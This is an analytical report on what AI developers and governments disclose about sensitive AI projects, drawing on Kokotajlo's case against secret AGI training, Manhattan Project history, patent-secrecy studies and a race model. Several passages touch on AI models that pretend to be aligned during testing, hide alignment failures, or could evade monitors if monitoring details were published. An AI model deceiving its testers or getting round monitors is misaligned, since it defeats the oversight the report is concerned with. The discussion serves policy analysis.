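# Public disclosure of sensitive AI projects: what governments and AI companies reveal, what they keep secret, and how they decide

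## What an AI project can disclose, and to whom

Companies and governments that build advanced AI know a lot about it that outsiders don't. Some of this information matters to citizens and lawmakers, who have to decide what rules such projects should follow. Some of it would help a competitor copy the work, or an attacker steal or misuse it. The same document often contains both kinds. The argument over disclosure of sensitive AI projects is mostly about which facts to disclose, to whom, and how soon.

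Suppose a company finishes training a new model in March, and by May the model does most of the company's research. It proposes experiments, writes the code, runs the tests and drafts the conclusions, while the human researchers mostly choose among its suggestions. No customer has used it. The company could say nothing, or confirm in one sentence that the model exists. It could publish the model's test scores, describe the times it misbehaved during testing, or explain who has the authority to switch the model off. It could even publish the training recipe or release the model for anyone to download. It could also tell a regulator in May and the public in December, or tell nobody until the information was only of historical interest.

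The company is invented, but the situation is close to real ones. AI companies usually use their frontier models, the most capable of their time, internally before anyone else can use them, a practice known as internal deployment. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its public launch, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026). Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, internally from 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. Some models may only ever be used internally, a possibility that *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) considers alongside the more familiar case of eventual release.

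Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer in the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research internal, and a fifth expected public deployment. The sample is small, and participants also named pressures against secrecy, including the need to earn money from a model, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting. More recently, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people inside them are debating whether to stop releasing frontier models altogether. Mills's more than two dozen sources are all unnamed, so readers cannot check how big the gap is.

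Outsiders are normally in that position. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, found that the public and policymakers know little about how developers build, safeguard, test and deploy most advanced models. They thought this was particularly true of internally deployed systems. A year earlier, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, had found "systemic opacity in key areas", including safety practices and testing before deployment. Outside access has improved a little since then. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, describe a recent assessment for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave the evaluation group METR access to their most capable internal models.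 Other outsiders still depend on what METR can publish.

### Six layers of information

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), argued that openness has several dimensions, each a matter of degree. A developer can be more or less open about each of its science, code, data, safety techniques, capabilities, goals and governance, and the effects differ. For a single project, it helps to order the information roughly from what a citizen would ask about first to what a thief would most want.

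The outermost layer is the fact that the project exists, which takes one sentence to disclose in the example. Charnock and colleagues count even early knowledge of a new training run as sensitive business information, because it warns competitors well before release.

A project can also disclose what its model can do. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies report scores on a few public tests of research ability and describe in broad terms where their internal models outperform their public ones. Anthropic has done some of this. It published detailed test results for Mythos Preview and reported that the model had made its staff four times as productive on average.

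Risks and safeguards form a third layer, and some parts of it are safer to disclose than others. Charnock and colleagues distinguish alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards that catch particular violations by a user or by the model itself. A company can usually describe its alignment training without exposing a weakness, but a precise description of its monitoring software could help anyone trying to evade the monitor, including a misaligned model.

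The next kind of information is who controls the project, including how many employees can use the model, what they may not do with it, and who can stop it. Disclosing this gives a rival little of technical value. It is more likely to embarrass the company, if nobody has decided these questions. Charnock and colleagues also report a concern that a company under pressure to publish its governance arrangements may avoid examining them too closely.

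These four layers contain most of the policy information about a project, which is what citizens and lawmakers need to judge it. The other two contain mostly technical secrets, which are details that would help someone copy, steal or misuse the work.

One category of information is how the company built the model: the training methods, the data and the computing power. Even some of this matters for policy. Bengio and colleagues accept that companies have legitimate reasons to say little about training data, such as intellectual property and security, but add that silence can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material. Data choices also affect safety. Researchers have shown that filtering training data can keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge about biological threats, so a regulator who knows nothing about the data lacks information relevant to the risk.

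The code and the weights are the core of an AI project. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how the model behaves. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model and retrain it to remove its safety measures. Releasing the weights is the hardest disclosure for a company to take back.

The order is only a guide, because facts in one layer can reveal facts in another. For example, outsiders could use the share of a company's computing power that goes to internal models to estimate how fast AI is taking over AI research, which is plainly policy information. Competitors could use the same figure to infer the company's research strategy, and might speed up their own programmes in response. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing a normalised or summary figure instead of the raw one. Whether a summary can stay useful without revealing sensitive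 information has to be judged case by case.

### Disclosure and release

Bengio and colleagues distinguish open-weight releases, in which anyone can download the model's weights, from closed-weight releases, in which people send requests to a copy that the company runs on its own computers. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release, in which a model's openness would depend on risk assessment and demonstrated safety.

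A company can disclose a lot about a model without releasing it to the public. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it published a long account of the model's abilities and testing and gave access to a small set of cybersecurity partners. It had no plan to sell the model generally, on the grounds that wide availability would speed up attacks on major operating systems and browsers. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) lists other ways to be open that don't require releasing a system, such as publishing the principles behind decisions, explaining why a release did or did not happen, and letting outsiders visit the laboratory. Conversely, millions of people can use a model every day without learning anything about its training data or who inside the company can override its safeguards.

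Release and disclosure get mixed up because people who can use a model can test it and learn something about it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) relies partly on this in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, which proposes that no company should use a model to build its successor until the public has had access to it for at least 90 days. Patel argues that if a company does not trust its monitoring enough to let customers use a model, it should trust that monitoring even less when the model is training the next one. This is a serious argument about which uses of a model a company should allow itself, but the proposal would not fully inform outsiders. Patel allows that released versions might sensibly refuse to do frontier AI research, so that foreign competitors cannot use them for it. Outsiders testing such a version could not measure its ability to do that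 research, which is the ability that matters most in the example, and would still need the company to tell them about it.

A company that withholds a model still has to decide what to disclose about it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." One reason, according to Delaney and colleagues, is that internal models often have access to the company's training systems and security controls. Another is that staff may use versions without the filters applied to public users.

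### Audiences and timing

A public statement reaches everyone, including rivals and attackers, so much of the practical work of disclosure is finding ways to tell some people but not others.

The usual method is tiered disclosure, in which the public gets a summary and regulators or vetted reviewers get fuller detail. Delaney and colleagues apply this to reports on internal models. They would put most findings about AI misbehaviour in a form suitable for a public summary, but move the measures against disloyal employees into a confidential annex, because publishing them would help those employees. Charnock and colleagues recommend a high-level public report, redacted where necessary, and private reports for regulators and external reviewers. An external reviewer is a person or body outside the company that sees non-public material to judge the company's claims.

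Legislators fit this scheme badly. They write the rules, but they don't automatically receive confidential reports made to regulators, so for many purposes they know only what the public knows. They also answer to voters who have seen only the summary.

Companies can also share with allied governments what they keep from the public. The American companies Anthropic and OpenAI have given government testers in both Britain and the United States access to non-public versions of their safety filters. The testers found ways around the filters, and the companies used those findings to strengthen them. Governments may also get access sooner than the public. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 encouraging developers to give the US government and certain operators of critical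 infrastructure 30 days of access before release. Earlier drafts had said 90 days.

Rival companies mostly see the same disclosures as the public, but a company may want to share some things with them, such as safety techniques. A method for catching a misbehaving model protects people whichever company uses it. Bostrom thought openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", provided it did not lead to too much openness of other kinds.

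Deciding when to disclose is harder than deciding whom to tell. Before training begins, a company can disclose only its plans, and any statement about capabilities is partly a guess because developers cannot always predict what a new model will do. At release, companies customarily publish a system card, which describes the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. But a company may make the important discovery between these two points. In the example, the company learns in May that its model can do most of the research, and it has no launch planned. If a company waits until release to disclose such a discovery and never releases the model, the public will not learn about it.

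Charnock and colleagues point out that internal systems change continuously, through further training and new uses, so there is no natural date for a report. They propose a report every 90 days or whenever the company's use of internal models changes significantly, whichever comes sooner. They also see a use for short delays. A company could tell regulators immediately how an internal model relates to its public ones, and tell everyone else a little later, when that information has less commercial value.

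Some disclosure comes years later. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) noted with approval that, under the US rules on government secrets, "No information may remain classified indefinitely". Companies face no equivalent limit, and a trade secret can last as long as its owner manages to keep it.

### Three grounds for withholding

People who decline to disclose something about an AI project usually give one of three reasons, each associated with a different kind of institution.

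Governments can classify information, which means restricting it by law because its release could harm national security. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which set out a uniform system for classified information in the United States, opens by stating that democratic principles require that people know what their government is doing, but that national defence has required some information to stay confidential. A company may hold classified material if it works for the government, but it cannot classify its own research just because it would prefer not to discuss it.

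Companies withhold some information by claiming it as a trade secret, which is business information that is valuable because competitors lack it and that its owner takes steps to protect. The claim concerns the owner's commercial position, so it can be sound even if publication would not harm the public.

Anyone can invoke an information hazard, though the term has no legal force of its own. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined it as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom distinguished several types. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Model weights are an AI counterpart. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that is enough for a capable reader to work out the rest. Bostrom observed that showing a nuclear bomb is possible makes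 others more likely to succeed in building one. Similarly, other laboratories would learn from the one-sentence announcement in the example that a model able to do most of a company's research is within reach. An attention hazard arises, even when the facts are already public, if someone points out which ones would be useful to an attacker.

None of this justifies secrecy in general. Bostrom thought the best response to an information hazard is often to ignore it, because the benefits of the information are so much larger than the risks. Clumsy suppression can also make things worse, since an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable.

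The three grounds are easy to confuse, partly because a single fact can fall under all of them. Suppose the company in the example has found a method that lets its model do research reliably for a week without supervision. Competitors would copy the method, so it is a trade secret. A hostile state would want it too, so officials may want it classified if the government has a hand in the project. The method is also an information hazard, because a careless laboratory might use it to run a model that the laboratory could not control.

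The term "information hazard" adds to the confusion because Bostrom's definition does not specify who is harmed. His catalogue includes an "enemy hazard", with national security as the standard case, and an "intellectual property hazard", in which a firm loses ground because a competitor has obtained its ideas. A company that calls its training method an information hazard may therefore be telling the truth while meaning only that disclosure would lose it money, though most listeners will take this as a warning about public safety.

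Who can see withheld information, and when, depends on the reason for withholding it. If the worry is commercial, a regulator bound to confidentiality can usually see the material, and the worry fades once competitors have caught up. If the worry is misuse, the information can go to readers who would neither misuse it nor let it leak, and the danger may pass once a defence is in place. Classified material can go only to people with official permission to see it, even if others would do no harm with it. If a company gives "safety" as its reason every time, outsiders can't tell which of these arrangements would be enough. The company may also be hiding a wish to avoid looking bad, which is not a valid reason for secrecy and which Charnock and colleagues found in most kinds of disclosure they examined. Bostrom, who took the dangers of knowledge more seriously than most, still warned that policies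 restricting information have often served special interests, and that outsiders have reason to be sceptical when insiders say their dealings need protection from scrutiny.

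## The case for telling the public, and what secrecy costs

A company whose model has just taken over most of its research has obvious reasons to keep quiet, but the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* argues that this silence would be dangerous for everyone else. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote the essay and now leads a forecasting group, defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as an AI system at least as good as the best human at every cognitive task. He thinks there is a good chance that someone will train one before the end of this decade.

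### The argument against training AGI in secret

Kokotajlo starts from a guess that three to nine months usually pass between when a frontier capability first exists and when it is publicly announced. GPT-4's six months of internal use fit that range. Claude Mythos Preview's six weeks of internal use fall short of it, though the capability may have existed before staff began using the model.

He expects leaders to lengthen the delay once their models can automate research. They would fear that disclosure might cause a public backlash, make competitors race harder, and help enemies get the project slowed or shut down. The project would also be easier to keep secret, because one that relies on AI researchers needs fewer human ones.

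During those months, a few dozen people would have to work out whether the newest models could be trusted. A similarly small group of company leaders and a few executive branch officials would read their reports and decide which worries to take seriously. Suppose a model behaves well in every test but might be pretending. Researchers propose rebuilding it so they can monitor its thinking, but this would take a lot of time and money, produce a weaker system, and might not work. If the project is secret, almost nobody outside that small group could argue about whether to rebuild the model.

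Kokotajlo expects the White House to be involved even if the project's leaders have bad intentions. A president who knew nothing about the project might shut it down after hearing from a whistleblower. But if the company had already persuaded the president that secrecy protects the country from China, the president would be more likely to see the whistleblower as a traitor. The White House would also hesitate to consult many outside experts, since any of them could leak.

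He thinks this creates two dangers. One is that the group approves a misaligned system, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended. Kokotajlo thinks a hurried project should expect many alignment failures that its staff can notice and fix, and at least a few that lead the model to hide the problem. If the model is more capable than its overseers and has broad access to the company's systems, a single hidden failure could be catastrophic. His rough percentages for the possible outcomes are not much use, because they add up to only 95% and the largest, 35%, belongs to a category missing from the essay's list of definitions.

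The other danger is that, if alignment succeeds, the same few people will control a system that could help them take over the government. They might also be tempted by smaller abuses. For example, leaders who had taken reckless risks might fear a trial if they gave up control, and ask their AI how to avoid one. This part of the argument doesn't assume that alignment is hard, so even someone who thinks it will be easy has to explain why such a small group should hold that much power.

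Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he thought it would intensify the race to AGI, and that whoever cut corners on safety or used AGI most aggressively would win. He believed the best protection against bad people seizing power was for good people to build AGI first. He now thinks that rivals will race about as hard as they can regardless, that the Chinese government will find out what is happening anyway, and that even good people would be tempted in such chaotic conditions. He had also treated openness as a choice between publishing everything and publishing nothing. As a compromise, he now proposes giving the public most of the policy information while keeping the weights away from terrorists.

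He proposes that chief executives promise publicly not to train AGI in secret, and that companies and governments back the promise with reporting requirements. Once a company's models passed an agreed score on certain tests, the company would have to publish the best scores of its internal models. It would give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model it was still using internally. It would also publish a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough, and let employees criticise that case in public without getting approval first.

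Kokotajlo says he is not confident in the argument and is even less confident in the remedies. The obvious objection is that disclosure may speed up rivals, which researchers have studied with race models. Kokotajlo accepts that bad actors would learn some things sooner, but thinks project leaders and officials will exaggerate the harm.

The outside access looks like the riskiest of his remedies, since fear of misuse led Anthropic to limit Mythos Preview to a few partners. An attacker could try to bribe or impersonate any of ten thousand account holders, and the company would have to rely on its monitoring to catch the misuse. Publishing test scores and safety cases carries less of this risk, so a company could start with those.

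It is also unclear how much difference publicity would make, because the same small group would still make the decisions. Kokotajlo concedes this, but he expects 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to go into checking the safety case and studying the models, and a wider range of people to join the discussion. He doesn't derive those multiples, so they are best read as "a lot more". Even without them, it is plausible that a few dozen people will miss things that thousands would catch.

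### What Congress and Stalin knew about the bomb

Kokotajlo's main historical example is the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb. He writes that its leaders kept it secret from Congress, partly because they feared losing their funding, but failed to keep it secret from the Soviet Union. His account is mostly right, with some complications.

In Statecraft's interview *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, *New York Times* reporter Catie Edmondson described how the project was funded. At first officials used money Congress had approved for other purposes, including for the Army Corps of Engineers. In 1944 they briefed seven or eight legislators and got $800 million under the heading "expediting production". Edmondson found no real debate about the bill's contents on the floor of either chamber. One senator learned of the secret briefing by telephone an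 hour beforehand and was told not to say where he was going, even to his staff.

Edmondson's earlier newspaper article on the subject should be read with some caution. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *How Not To Do History, by The New York Times* (2024) quotes the historian Barton Bernstein, who complained that the article presented long-known facts as discoveries and contained several errors. But there is also good evidence from the time. In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, Robert Patterson (1945), who had dealt with Congress as the War Department's second-ranking civilian, called it a "constant problem" to get the money while guarding the secret.

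By February 1945, when Patterson wrote his memo, the project employed 120,000 people, and members of Congress were hearing about it from their constituents. He reported rumours of great waste and a "growing restlessness and impatience" among members who could get no official information. The War Department had refused to let a Senate committee under Harry Truman visit the site at Pasco, Washington. Two weeks before the memo, Patterson had told a House subcommittee in closed session that the project had cost $1.2 billion and was very important to winning the war, but he declined to answer several other questions.

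Patterson met Albert Engel, a Republican on the House subcommittee for military spending, and two of Engel's colleagues. He told them that he did not know the nature of the project himself and asked them not to discuss it in public. Engel replied that he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson recommended showing Engel a rough breakdown of costs, which he thought would satisfy him "for the time being", and arranging for a few trusted legislators to tour the main sites. According to Edmondson, Engel and a handful of others eventually visited the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

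A few leaders in Congress knew the project was meant to build a bomb, and some other members knew that a huge project existed and roughly what it cost. But most of Congress had no way to judge whether the project was wise or what risks it carried.

The evidence about motive is less clear. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* says the secrecy was meant to keep Germany and Japan ignorant, avoid spurring a German bomb programme, prevent spying and sabotage, and preserve surprise. It does not list fear of Congress. Patterson was plainly trying to keep legislators at a distance, which fits Kokotajlo's account, but Patterson's memo doesn't show that he expected them to cancel the project.

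Soviet intelligence was much better informed than Congress. Britain decided in 1941 to begin research on a bomb, and an informant in its civil service told the Soviets within days, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*. Soviet spies also heard of the American project before the FBI did. Two scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, later passed on details of the weapon's design. A US Department of Energy history, published by its scientific information office, OSTI, dates Hall's first contact with Soviet intelligence to November 1944. That was three months before Patterson was deciding whether Engel could see a list of costs. Stalin already knew about the new weapon when Truman, by then president, told him about it in July 1945, according to the physicist Jeremy Bernstein in a book review, *Jeremy Bernstein on Garry Wills'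 'Bomb Power'*.

Manhattan Project officials overestimated how well they had kept its secrets. *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Steven Aftergood, 2014) quotes an internal history from 1944 in which they expressed confidence that they had prevented any substantial leak to foreign spies.

These facts support Kokotajlo's claim that keeping the legislature ignorant does little to stop a determined foreign rival. Fuchs and Hall worked inside the project, so Moscow would have had their information no matter what Engel knew. But the secrecy was aimed first at Germany and Japan, and the Soviet success doesn't show that it was useless against those countries. A careless remark in Congress could have revealed to Germany that the project existed, which was one of the facts the project's leaders most wanted to hide.

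The example is weaker support for the idea that disclosure does little harm because rivals will find out anyway. The historian John Earl Haynes, in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Manhattan Project Spies*, says that espionage saved the Soviets from repeating the Americans' failed approaches, so they built a bomb in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost. They would eventually have built one without it. Technical secrets were therefore worth protecting, even though the protection failed. This fits Kokotajlo's compromise better than it fits either full secrecy or full publication.

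### Disputes inside a secret project

The Manhattan Project also achieved its aim quickly and in secret, which needs explaining if secrecy is so bad for judgement. Arthur Kantrowitz, an engineering professor who had chaired a research company, offered an explanation in *The Weapon of Openness* (1989). The essay takes its title from the physicist Niels Bohr, who thought openness was the best weapon of a democracy. Kantrowitz defined openness as public access to the information needed for public decisions, which is close to what this report calls policy information.

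The essay's main distinction is between ordinary errors and "cherished" ones. Staff can correct an ordinary error without embarrassing anyone powerful, but powerful people want to keep a cherished error because their money, prestige or political position depends on it. In open science, critics attack such errors at meetings and in journals, where outsiders can judge the arguments. In a secret project, critics can't appeal to outsiders, so the dispute becomes a political battle that the stronger side wins, though both sides usually still use scientific language.

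At the company whose model does most of the research, a junior researcher might think that the main test for deception is unreliable after the head of research, who designed it, has told the board that the model passed. Academics could try to break the test if it were public, but if it is secret, the researcher has to persuade people who would be embarrassed to agree.

Kantrowitz thought secrecy also corrupts an organisation over time, because people learn that they can safely use it to hide mistakes or beat rival agencies. President Reagan's 1982 order on classified information forbade officials to classify information to conceal crimes, inefficiency or embarrassment, and Kantrowitz read this prohibition as a summary of how people abuse secrecy. He thought a new organisation, set up in an emergency by people who still have the habits of open science, could work well in secret for a few years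 before the corruption spread. He believed the Manhattan Project succeeded because it was new, and that an agency with decades of secrecy behind it would have done worse.

Kantrowitz proposed cheap, unclassified research kept apart from the secret work. The test case was the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's planned defence against nuclear missiles, whose success depended partly on telling warheads from decoys. Kantrowitz accepted that particular decoy designs should stay secret, but wanted open research on the underlying science so that the public debate would be more than a contest between experts citing secret information. A similar division is possible in AI, where outsiders can study how models learn to deceive their testers without seeing any company's monitoring software.

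The essay contains very little evidence. Kantrowitz noted that technology had developed fastest in open societies, but those societies differed from others in many ways besides openness. He admitted that scientists like himself start with a strong bias towards openness. Some secretive agencies have done technical work for decades, and he did not show that they got steadily worse.

Private companies are another difficulty for Kantrowitz's argument, since they routinely develop products in secret and stay in business. One answer is that customers eventually find a company's errors. Customers can't do this for an AI model used only inside the company, so the argument may apply better to such a model than to an ordinary product.

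### Total research transparency

The AI Futures Project has since proposed a much more radical step than publishing scores and safety cases. Under its "Plan A", the United States and China would agree to regulate frontier AI together, relying on what the group calls total research transparency. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, whose author works at the evaluation group METR, this means roughly that anyone could see anything that any AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs, and run any experiment that a researcher can run. The weights would stay locked away, even from the researchers, and so would customer data.

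The blog supports this idea with its author's experience. METR had recently prepared a public report on the risk that AI companies lose control of their models. To publish any fact, METR's staff had to explain in advance how it bore on that risk. They could ask about a specific worry, such as whether a model reasons in a form people can't read, but could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail. For months, only a small group inside METR could see and discuss all the answers. When the group could talk to more colleagues, those colleagues raised many considerations the group had missed. This is one person's account, but it is a recent example of what Kantrowitz feared, and it happened at an organisation whose job is to find problems.

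Under total transparency, nobody would have to guess which facts will matter later. Agreed rules would be easier to enforce, because researchers at competing companies could see what a rival was doing, and they have the skill and motive to notice violations. A company would also find it harder to train a secret loyalty to itself into a system used by governments and armies.

The blog's author says that total transparency would essentially wipe out some of the most valuable intellectual property in the world and give up a big part of the American lead over China. It would also disclose most of the technical details that Kokotajlo's earlier compromise left secret. Securing the model weights protects much less once the training recipe is public, because anyone with enough computing power could train a similar model. The scheme therefore also needs limits on computing power. Plan A includes them,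 but a country or company that adopted total transparency alone would not have that protection. The blog's author expects to end up with something more limited, based on external reviewers.

### What secrecy did to inventions

Nobody has measured the harm secrecy does to AI projects, but economists have measured its effects on other inventions. The US patent office can issue a secrecy order, which forbids an inventor to disclose an invention and delays the patent until the order is lifted. Daniel Gross's *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2022) examines the orders issued during the Second World War. There were more than 11,000, about one for every 25 patent applications, and the office cancelled nearly all the remaining ones at once in November 1945.

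Gross compared companies' patenting before and after the war. Companies with a larger share of their wartime patent applications made secret were more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was mainly found among small companies and among those without government research contracts. A company with a contract at least had the government as a customer for its secret work.

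Gross then looked at follow-on invention, using citations from later patents as a rough measure. An invention filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years, while one filed in early 1945 stayed secret for months. He compared both with non-secret patents from the same field and year. Among companies without government contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940. When he included the contractors, the difference disappeared. The missing citations were mostly from patents filed three or four years after the original, so the secret inventions were not permanently forgotten.

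Secrecy also kept products off the market, at least at one company. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical maker Du Pont for 572 terms that first appeared in patents during the war. Almost none of the terms from secret patents were in the 1944 and 1946 editions, compared with about a tenth of the other terms. The gap had closed by 1949.

But Gross also found that the orders kept inventions out of public view, as the government wanted. He tracked how new technical words from patent titles spread through books and the text of other patents. Words from the secret patents did not spread noticeably until 1945, when the orders ended.

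The wartime economy was unusual, so a study of more recent secrecy orders is helpful. In *Do patents enable disclosure?*, Gaétan de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024) used orders issued under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 on patents filed between 1982 and 2000. Nobody can cite an invention while it is secret, so they looked at the older patents on which the secret inventions had built.

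Suppose later inventors have cited two old radar patents from the same year equally often. In 1988, one inventor builds on the first patent, and the government makes the new invention secret. Another inventor builds on the second, and the patent office publishes the new invention as usual. If publication helps other people invent, the second old patent should receive more citations than the first from then on.

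Old patents linked to secret inventions received far fewer citations than those linked to published ones. The main comparison covered 505 old patents linked to inventions that had stayed secret for more than three years, and 1,244 matched patents linked to published inventions. During the secrecy period, the first group received about 1.35 fewer citations per patent. De Rassenfosse and colleagues report this as a 41% reduction, relative to the whole sample's average of 3.31. The reduction is about 36% relative to the published group's own average, and an alternative statistical model gave 29%. By five years after the secret patents were published, the main estimate had grown to 45%, so inventors had not caught up.

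The researchers also checked secrecy orders that had lasted less than a year. Patents at the time normally took about two years to appear anyway, so these short orders should have had no effect, and the researchers found none. A harder problem is that inventors in sensitive fields may have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents, and the researchers could not observe inventions that nobody filed. However, they also found a decline in citations from companies that did no research for the Defense Department. These companies had less reason to expect secrecy orders, so the decline makes a real loss of inventions more likely.

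Both studies suggest that people outside a secret project lose ideas they would have built on. This applies most directly to safety techniques. If a company finds a better way to detect deception in its models and tells nobody, researchers elsewhere can't improve it, and the loss may continue after the company publishes.

The evidence has serious limits as a guide to AI policy more generally. The orders prevented disclosure, but they also took away patent protection and often the chance to sell the invention. An AI company that keeps its methods secret can still earn money from them. In the second study's main comparison, the secrecy lasted for years, while Kokotajlo is worried about months. Months may matter more in AI, where research moves faster, but patent data can't show how much more.

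Fewer follow-on inventions are also not always a loss. Keeping a method of attack secret is meant to stop other people from building on it. Kokotajlo is most concerned about a mistaken safety judgement that nobody outside could challenge and about a small group gaining too much power, and citations measure neither harm. The patent studies are good evidence that withholding technical information slows other people's research, but almost no evidence about the effects of withholding policy information, such as what a model can do or who controls it.

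### When openness doesn't help

People can also demand openness for bad reasons. In 2019 FAS, which has long campaigned against excessive government secrecy, gave two examples from the first Trump administration. The president and his allies pressed for the name of a whistleblower whose identity the law protected. Revealing it would have deterred other whistleblowers. The Environmental Protection Agency proposed to ignore scientific research when regulating hazardous materials unless all the underlying data were public. That would have excluded even sound studies if they were based on confidential medical records.

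Something like the second case could happen with AI. A company that disliked a regulator's findings on biological weapons could insist that the regulator either publish every test question or drop the findings. The demand would sound like a request for accountability, but publishing the questions might help someone build a weapon.

Disclosed documents can also go unread. FAS noted that archives hold many millions of pages of carefully declassified government records that neither the public nor specialists have read. An AI company could publish a safety case of several hundred pages that almost nobody outside the company had the time or skill to check. Giving researchers access to the models themselves, as Kokotajlo proposes, would partly address this problem, but it is also the part of his proposal with the greatest security risk.

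Even careful readers need some power to act on what they find. Engel sat on a subcommittee that dealt with the War Department's money and could threaten an investigation, so Patterson recommended giving him some figures within days. Someone who finds a flaw in a company's published safety case has no comparable power over the company unless a law, an investor or a large customer provides it.

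## How disclosure affects rivals and people who would misuse the work

Rivals and attackers read the same announcements as citizens. Kokotajlo now thinks this does less harm than he once believed. Formal models support his earlier worry, but they don't show that secrecy is always safer.

### What an announcement gives away

Even a one-sentence announcement that a model does most of a company's research is an idea hazard, because it proves that such a model is possible. Suppose a rival turned down a similar project that would cost $1 billion and earn $5 billion if it worked. The rival put the chance of success at 10%, so the expected earnings were only $500 million. If the announcement raises its estimate to 80%, the expected earnings rise to $4 billion, four times the cost.

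A month before the first test explosion, a committee of Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago, chaired by the physicist James Franck, predicted that without international control an arms race was "certain to ensue following the first revelation" of the American bomb, according to an extract in La Radioactivité's *The Scientists who opposed dropping atomic bombs on Japan*. *The Franck Report* (1945) argued that secrecy wouldn't help for long, because Soviet scientists had understood the basic facts in 1940 and could retrace the American steps within a few years, however hard the Americans tried to hide them. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

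An announcement can also show rivals which approach is promising. If the company adds that most of the improvement came from training the model on long research projects, a rival can drop its other approaches. When most research effort goes into finding out what doesn't work, a hint like this may be almost as useful as the method itself.

Announcements also show rivals how far behind they are and show thieves whose computers are worth breaking into. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, writing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), thought that the leading AI companies were far from ready to stop sophisticated state attackers. A detailed technical publication can reveal the method itself, making theft unnecessary.

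When a company announces what its model can do, it proves that the capability is possible, but it can usually keep the method secret. Deciding whether to disclose who is ahead is harder, because citizens want to know and competitors react to the information. Most formal work on technology races is about this reaction.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the resulting disaster is equally bad for everyone.

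A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 minus a number called enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care which team succeeds, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, one leads by 0.2, and the enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the other team can expect 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 by accepting defeat. To overtake, it must make up the 0.2 by choosing a safety level just under 0.4. It would then win and could expect almost 0.4, which is better than 0.3, so it overtakes.

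The leader anticipates this and lowers its own safety level to 0.4. The laggard then gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by accepting defeat. Overtaking would require a safety level just under 0.2, which is worth just under 0.2, so the laggard no longer gains by it and the leader can stop there. The leader wins the race, with a 60% chance of disaster.

The same reasoning works for any numbers. Call the leader's safety level s, its lead Δ and the enmity e. The laggard gets (1 − e)s by accepting defeat and at most s − Δ by overtaking. It accepts defeat if

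(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

As long as the leader still wins, more safety can only help it, so it chooses the highest safety level that keeps the laggard from overtaking. That level is the lead divided by the enmity, capped at 1, as Armstrong and colleagues report.

If the lead in the example shrinks to 0.1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2. If the two teams are tied, it falls to zero and disaster is certain. But if the lead stays at 0.2 and the enmity falls to 0.2, the leader can choose complete safety.

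### Does it help if teams know less?

Armstrong and colleagues compared this case with two others, one where each team knows only its own capability and one where no team knows even its own. The model draws each capability at random between 0 and a maximum. A high maximum means that skill matters a lot compared with cutting corners.

With two teams and no information, each team chooses the maximum capability divided by twice the enmity. With private information, a team divides its own capability by 1 plus the enmity. Both are capped at 1. Putting some numbers into the paper's formulas gives these chances of disaster:

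| Maximum capability | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

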